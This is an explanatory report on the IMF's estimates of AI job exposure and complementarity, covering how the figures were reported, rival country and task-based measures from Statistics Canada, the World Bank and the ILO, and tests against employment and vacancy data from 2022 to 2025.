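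The Nigerian newspaper *Daily Trust* covered the same event in an article republished by the news site allAfrica, *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs* (2026). The headline is wrong because 60 percent is the figure for advanced economies. The article's first sentence correctly gives the global figure as about 40 percent.

Georgieva's written account is closer to the note. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, an IMF blog post of October 15, Georgieva (2026) wrote that "roughly 40 percent of jobs globally are exposed to AI" and that exposure rises to about 60 percent in advanced economies. She added that AI had had no apparent impact on the job market so far. She did not explain that "exposed" means above the median in exposure.

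### Whether the IMF has updated the estimates

The 40 percent global figure appears to be the original one. In her October 2026 post, Georgieva links it to the January 2024 note. Fore links the same number to the IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*. AI improved greatly between January 2024 and October 2026, but with this method that alone would not raise the estimate.

The IMF's figure for low-income countries was 26 percent in January 2024 but 28 percent in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), another IMF staff discussion note. The IMF has not explained the change. The 2026 note cited the 2024 note for the global share and repeated its figures for advanced economies and emerging markets. The 28 may be a mistake, since the 2024 shares of 8 and 18 percent add up to 26.

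The *Daily Trust* article attributes the 23 percent figure to Georgieva's remarks in Bangkok. The most likely source is *Unlocking the Potential*, an IMF study of Africa from July 2026, in which Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to the latest ILO data. They found that 9.8 percent of workers in Africa were in high-exposure, high-complementarity jobs and 12.9 percent were in high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs, for a total of 22.7 percent, which rounds to 23.

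If the number came from there, it describes a region rather than an income group, and the two only partly overlap. The 2024 note classifies Bangladesh and Vietnam as low-income countries, while the African average includes richer economies such as South Africa and Botswana. The fall from 26 to 23 percent would then not be evidence that exposure in low-income countries has declined. Alternatively, the IMF may have recalculated the low-income figure without publishing the result, or the newspaper may have misheard it.

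According to allAfrica, Georgieva attributed the lower exposure of low-income countries to slower adoption of AI. The method does not account for adoption, so these countries would score lower even if every employer there used AI.

The African study also comes closest to updating the figures for the rest of the world. It puts about 55 percent of workers in Europe and the Western Hemisphere in high-exposure jobs, and between 34 and 38 percent in Asia-Pacific and in the Middle East and Central Asia. These figures are in line with the 2024 results, as expected from the same index and similar employment data.

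Schindler and colleagues change one step, however, by dividing high-exposure jobs at the median of C-AIOE, which combines θ with exposure, instead of the median of θ used in the 2024 note. Their high-exposure totals are comparable with the earlier ones, but their division between jobs that AI may support and jobs it may replace is not. That division also depends on the scale of AIOE, which is unclear in the working paper.

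The AIOE scores that Schindler and colleagues use rest on ratings that gig workers gave before ChatGPT existed. Schindler and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as exposure "with existing technology" and write that the index compares tasks with the capabilities of a current-generation AI system. Their study uses newer counts of workers in each occupation, but its measure of AI is no newer than the one behind the original 40 percent figure.

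## Re-use, rival measures and tests against employment data, 2024 to 2026

Both indexes use public data and simple averages, so other institutions can rebuild them for their own countries. Statistics Canada did this in 2024 in *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada*, which applied the scores to employees aged 18 to 64 in the 2016 and 2021 censuses. In May 2021, 31 percent of these employees (4.2 million people) had high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs, 29 percent (3.9 million) had high-exposure, high-complementarity jobs, and 40 percent (5.4 million) had low-exposure jobs. The shares had hardly changed since 2016.

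Canada's high-exposure total of 60 percent matches the IMF's figure for advanced economies. This means Canada has a typical mix of jobs for a rich country. The match is not independent evidence about AI, because both figures come from the same method.

The table shows how the study divided some of its 28 occupational groups.

| Percent of employees in each group | High exposure, low complementarity | High exposure, high complementarity | Low exposure |
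|---|---|---|---|
| Computing professionals | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Business and finance professionals | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Office support workers | 76 | 0 | 24 |
| Sales and service supervisors | 19 | 27 | 54 |
| Managers | 6 | 87 | 7 |
| Education professionals | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Nurses | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Industrial, electrical and construction trades | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The many zeros and hundreds arise because everyone in an occupation gets the same score. Every detailed computing occupation is above the median for exposure and below it for θ, so all computing professionals are in the first column. This does not mean that AI could replace them all. Their number grew by 39 percent between the two censuses, faster than any other group. They also build and maintain AI systems, as the study points out, and θ does not measure the demand for that work.

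Statistics Canada applied the index to video games, publishing, music and film. Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the jobs in these industries had high exposure and low complementarity, with the share exceeding 70 percent in video games. From November 2022 to November 2025, employment fell by 26 percent in film and by 15 percent among publishers of newspapers, magazines and books. But film had the lowest share of high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs of the four industries, and newspaper and book publishing had been shrinking for years. Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues do not attribute either decline to AI.

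The IMF's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia's Economies* (2025) applies the method to Asia. It classes about half of jobs in the region's advanced economies as exposed, compared with about a quarter in its emerging and developing ones. Around 40 percent of jobs in Singapore are highly complementary to AI, but only 3 percent in Laos.

Estimates for the same region can also differ. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* classifies 22 percent of South Asian jobs as exposed and about 70 percent of those as complementary. In the IMF working paper, the complementary share of exposed jobs in India was 54 percent (14 of 26 percentage points). India has most of South Asia's workers, so unless the World Bank gave every country equal weight, the gap probably comes from different exposure scores and data rather than from the other countries.

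### Differences in tasks between countries

All these applications keep the assumption that an occupation involves the same key tasks in every country. Pizzinelli and colleagues defended it by pointing to the detail of the ISCO-08 codes. The economists Piotr Lewandowski, Karol Madoń and Albert Park dropped the assumption in *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* and rebuilt the AIOE from workers' own accounts of what they do.

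They used surveys from 53 countries. Most of the data came from PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills. They added a survey of urban China and the World Bank's STEP survey, which covers towns and cities in 12 low- and middle-income countries. From these surveys they chose 18 questions, such as how often people use email, read manuals or do physical work for long periods.

The surveys do not ask about O*NET's abilities, so the economists needed a way to get from tasks to abilities. Using US data, they estimated how workers' answers relate to the importance and prevalence of each ability in their occupations. They kept 35 of the 52 abilities and calculated the exposure of worker $i$ in occupation $o$ as:

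$$\text{AIE}_{io} = \frac{1}{Y_o} \sum_{j=1}^{35} A_j \left( \sum_{n} \hat{\beta}_{jn} Q_{ni} \right)$$

$A_j$ is the exposure of ability $j$, as in the original AIOE. $Q_{ni}$ is the worker's answer to question $n$, $\hat{\beta}_{jn}$ is the US estimate of how that answer relates to ability $j$, and $Y_o$ is the number of abilities relevant to the occupation. A bookkeeper who works by email can therefore score higher than one who works on paper. In the United States, the new measure correlates at 0.91 with the original across two-digit occupations. For 55 countries without surveys, the economists predicted exposure from national data such as income, university enrollment and internet use. The full set of 108 countries covers about 89 percent of world employment.

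Average exposure in the least developed countries is about 0.5 US standard deviations below the US average with the original AIOE, and 0.8 below with the task-based measure. The paper's abstract also gives 0.8 for the gap between low-income and high-income countries. Differences in tasks within occupations account for 78 percent of the variation between the surveyed countries, differences in the mix of occupations account for 31 percent, and an interaction between the two subtracts 9 percent.

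Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that the IMF's January 2024 note overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries. They find that computer use explains the largest share of the variation between countries, 24 to 45 percent depending on the model. The mix of occupations explains about 19 percent in these models, and education, literacy and other worker characteristics explain about 17 percent.

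The importance of computers is partly built into the measure. The question about email helps to predict most of the 35 abilities, so a country where few people use email at work will get a low score almost automatically. That is reasonable for measuring what AI could do in jobs as they are now, because a chatbot is of little use to an office that keeps its records on paper. The measure is less suited to estimating what AI could do if the office bought computers. The IMF's method comes closer to estimating that, because it in effect treats every office as American.

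The evidence against the IMF's assumption also depends on how finely one defines an occupation. Lewandowski and colleagues mostly compare workers within two-digit occupation groups, so some of what they count as different tasks may be a different mix of jobs, such as more lawyers in one country and more dancers in another. But their results over time suggest that tasks are not fixed. Between the 2010s and the early 2020s, exposure rose in all 13 high-income countries with two rounds of the survey except Hungary, and changes in the mix of occupations contributed little.

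A second study, *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), reached a similar conclusion with a different index. The study, by researchers at the ILO and the World Bank, covers 135 countries with 67 percent of world employment. Its index starts from ratings of nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's occupational classification. The ratings combine a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI models.

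They use the spread of the task ratings, instead of θ, to separate jobs that AI may replace from jobs it may support. If AI could do nearly all of an occupation's tasks, they consider automation more likely. If it could do only some, they expect the worker to stay and use AI for part of the job. By this measure, about 8 percent of the world's workers are in jobs that AI is more likely to automate and 17 percent are in jobs it is more likely to support. The total of 25 percent is well below the IMF's 40, but the two figures measure different things because the ILO index does not divide occupations at the median. It also ranks some jobs very differently. Car, taxi and van drivers are exposed in the ILO index, while Statistics Canada put all transport and heavy equipment operators in the low-exposure group.

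Gmyrek and colleagues also looked at internet access, which neither AIOE nor θ includes. In the 49 countries with suitable data, 442 million workers have jobs that AI might support, but 67 million of them have no internet access. Workers at risk of automation are more often online, even in poor countries. In low-income countries, 13 percent of college graduates have jobs that lean toward automation, and 72 percent of those graduates have internet access. Poor countries could therefore lose office jobs to AI before many of their other workers can benefit from it.

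Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted for tasks by using the PIAAC and STEP surveys from 46 countries to predict exposure from computer use and three types of task: analytical, interpersonal and routine manual. The adjustment lowered Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka in the ranking and raised Japan and Singapore. Lewandowski and colleagues found differences in the same direction, but the two studies share much of their data and both rely on computer use. For the STEP countries, Gmyrek and colleagues estimated every type of task from workers' answers about computers, because many people had skipped the other questions.

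They also compared detailed four-digit occupations in seven countries, the level where the IMF's defense is strongest. The relationship between exposure and tasks was fairly similar across the seven, though Chile had more interpersonal work and computer use varied in the less exposed jobs. All seven are high-income countries, so the comparison supports the IMF's assumption only among richer economies. For poorer ones, the evidence suggests that the IMF's estimates are too high as a description of current work, though by how much is uncertain. Neither study checks whether the working conditions behind θ, such as responsibility for others' safety, also differ between countries.

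### Employment and vacancies since ChatGPT

If θ works as intended, AI should reduce demand for high-exposure jobs more where complementarity is low than where it is high. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) compares these two groups and low-exposure jobs, using Canada's monthly labor force survey and quarterly job vacancy survey.

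Employment grew in all three groups between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. In high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs it rose by about 10 percent for men and 5 percent for women, not significantly different from the other two groups. Real hourly wages rose by about 5 percent, again without a significant difference. Mehdi and Frenette cite several American studies with similar results for employment, including a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

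It may have been too early for a difference to appear. Only about 12 percent of Canadian businesses reported using AI in the year to mid-2025, and about 6 percent of those, or less than 1 percent of all businesses, said they had cut jobs because of it. The result is evidence against a large and rapid loss of jobs, but it is a weak test of whether θ identifies the right jobs.

Vacancies respond faster than employment because an employer can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. The table shows vacancies as a percentage of their level in the last quarter of 2022.

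| Quarter | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | 59 | 63 | 59 |
| Q2 2022 | 100 | 116 | 115 |
| Q4 2022 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q4 2023 | 88 | 72 | 74 |
| Q4 2024 | 76 | 60 | 57 |
| Q3 2025 | 71 | 54 | 53 |

Mehdi and Frenette emphasize that vacancies fell by almost 50 percent in both high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs and low-exposure jobs. The comparison between the two high-exposure groups is more important for θ. Vacancies fell by only about 30 percent in high-exposure, high-complementarity jobs, a statistically significant difference from the low-complementarity group and in the direction θ predicts.

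AI is not the only possible explanation. Vacancies in high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs fell by 13 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, while those in high-exposure, high-complementarity jobs were flat, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. The more complementary jobs also include many in health care, education and government, where hiring depends heavily on public spending. If AI were the main cause, vacancies should have fallen less in low-exposure jobs than in exposed jobs with low complementarity, but they fell just as far.

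The end of the pandemic hiring boom does not explain the whole gap either. Compared with late 2019, before the boom, vacancies in the third quarter of 2025 were 20 percent higher in high-exposure, high-complementarity jobs and 15 percent lower in high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs. Part of this difference may continue an older trend, since vacancies also grew faster in the more complementary jobs between 2015 and 2019.

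The Canadian data also show differences by age and experience that θ cannot capture, because it gives a junior and a senior programmer the same score. Employment in coding jobs grew about as fast as in other jobs, but the gains went mostly to workers aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated. Vacancies for coders with three years of experience or less fell by about 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent for more experienced coders. Outside coding, vacancies also fell more for inexperienced workers (roughly 45 percent) than for experienced ones (roughly 20 percent), so AI may not be the reason for the gap.

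The World Bank's South Asian study tests θ more directly. It used online job advertisements collected by the company Lightcast and compared the number for each occupation with its earlier level, after removing changes common to all occupations in a given month. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements fell for the most exposed jobs with the lowest complementarity, including software developers, accountants and call center agents. Demand for call center agents fell by 24 percent relative to demand for machine operators, who have little exposure. Advertisements for the most exposed jobs with the highest complementarity, such as lawyers, teachers and architects, followed about the same path as those for less exposed jobs.

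This is the pattern that θ predicts. Advertisements for less exposed jobs did not fall as far as those for more exposed jobs, whereas in Canada they did. But the World Bank reports that the decline began immediately, which is surprisingly fast for a technology employers still had to learn to use. Software and call centers may also have faced a slump for other reasons, as Canadian technology hiring did after its pandemic boom. Online advertisements also miss most informal and farm work, so the result applies to a small part of South Asia's labor market.

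The IMF's own test compares regions of the United States. In their January 2026 note, Jaumotte and colleagues found that five years after AI skills appeared, employment in high-exposure, low-complementarity occupations was 3.6 percent lower in regions with more demand for those skills than in regions with less. Comparing regions helps rule out causes that affect an occupation equally across the country, such as a national fall in demand for clerks, but not local causes, since regions that adopt AI early may differ in other ways.

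The five-year lag also means that these AI skills appeared by early 2021, well before ChatGPT. The result may therefore have much to do with older forms of AI, such as software that makes predictions from company data. Job advertisements that asked for AI skills offered higher wages, but demand for these skills did not raise total employment in these regions.

Yu and Huang analyzed 555 million Lightcast job advertisements from 84 countries between early 2021 and mid-2025. In high-income countries, advertisements for jobs in which AI could more easily substitute for workers fell by 5.8 percent relative to those for other jobs after ChatGPT's release. Yu and Huang controlled for exposure to generative AI, so the result supports the IMF paper's basic idea that exposed jobs differ in how easily AI can replace the worker. It does not establish that the 12 items in θ are the best way to measure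 that difference.

### How complementarity may change

Pizzinelli and colleagues expected complementarity to protect workers less over time, so they allowed for a lower weight $w$ on θ. Statistics Canada likewise warned in its 2024 study that the index may become less applicable as AI takes on more of the tasks people do now.

Lowering $w$ changes C-AIOE but not the four groups, which do not use it. Nurses would therefore still count as highly complementary even if responsibility and face-to-face contact no longer protected anyone's job. Evidence of that loss of protection would have to come from employment or hiring data instead.

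Canadian vacancies showed no sign of it by the third quarter of 2025. The gap between high-exposure jobs with high complementarity and those with low complementarity, on the scale used in the table above, was 15.9 points at the end of 2023, 16.1 at the end of 2024 and 17.3 in the third quarter of 2025. These numbers predate the AI systems released in 2026, and few Canadian businesses used AI at the time.

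A single weight also implies that all the components of θ weaken together. Better software could reduce the protection from long training or skilled communication while leaving outdoor work almost as hard to automate as before. Lawyers might then become easier to replace, while nurses would not, because they have to be physically close to their patients. The index would need a separate weight for each component to capture this, and someone would have to revise them as AI improved.
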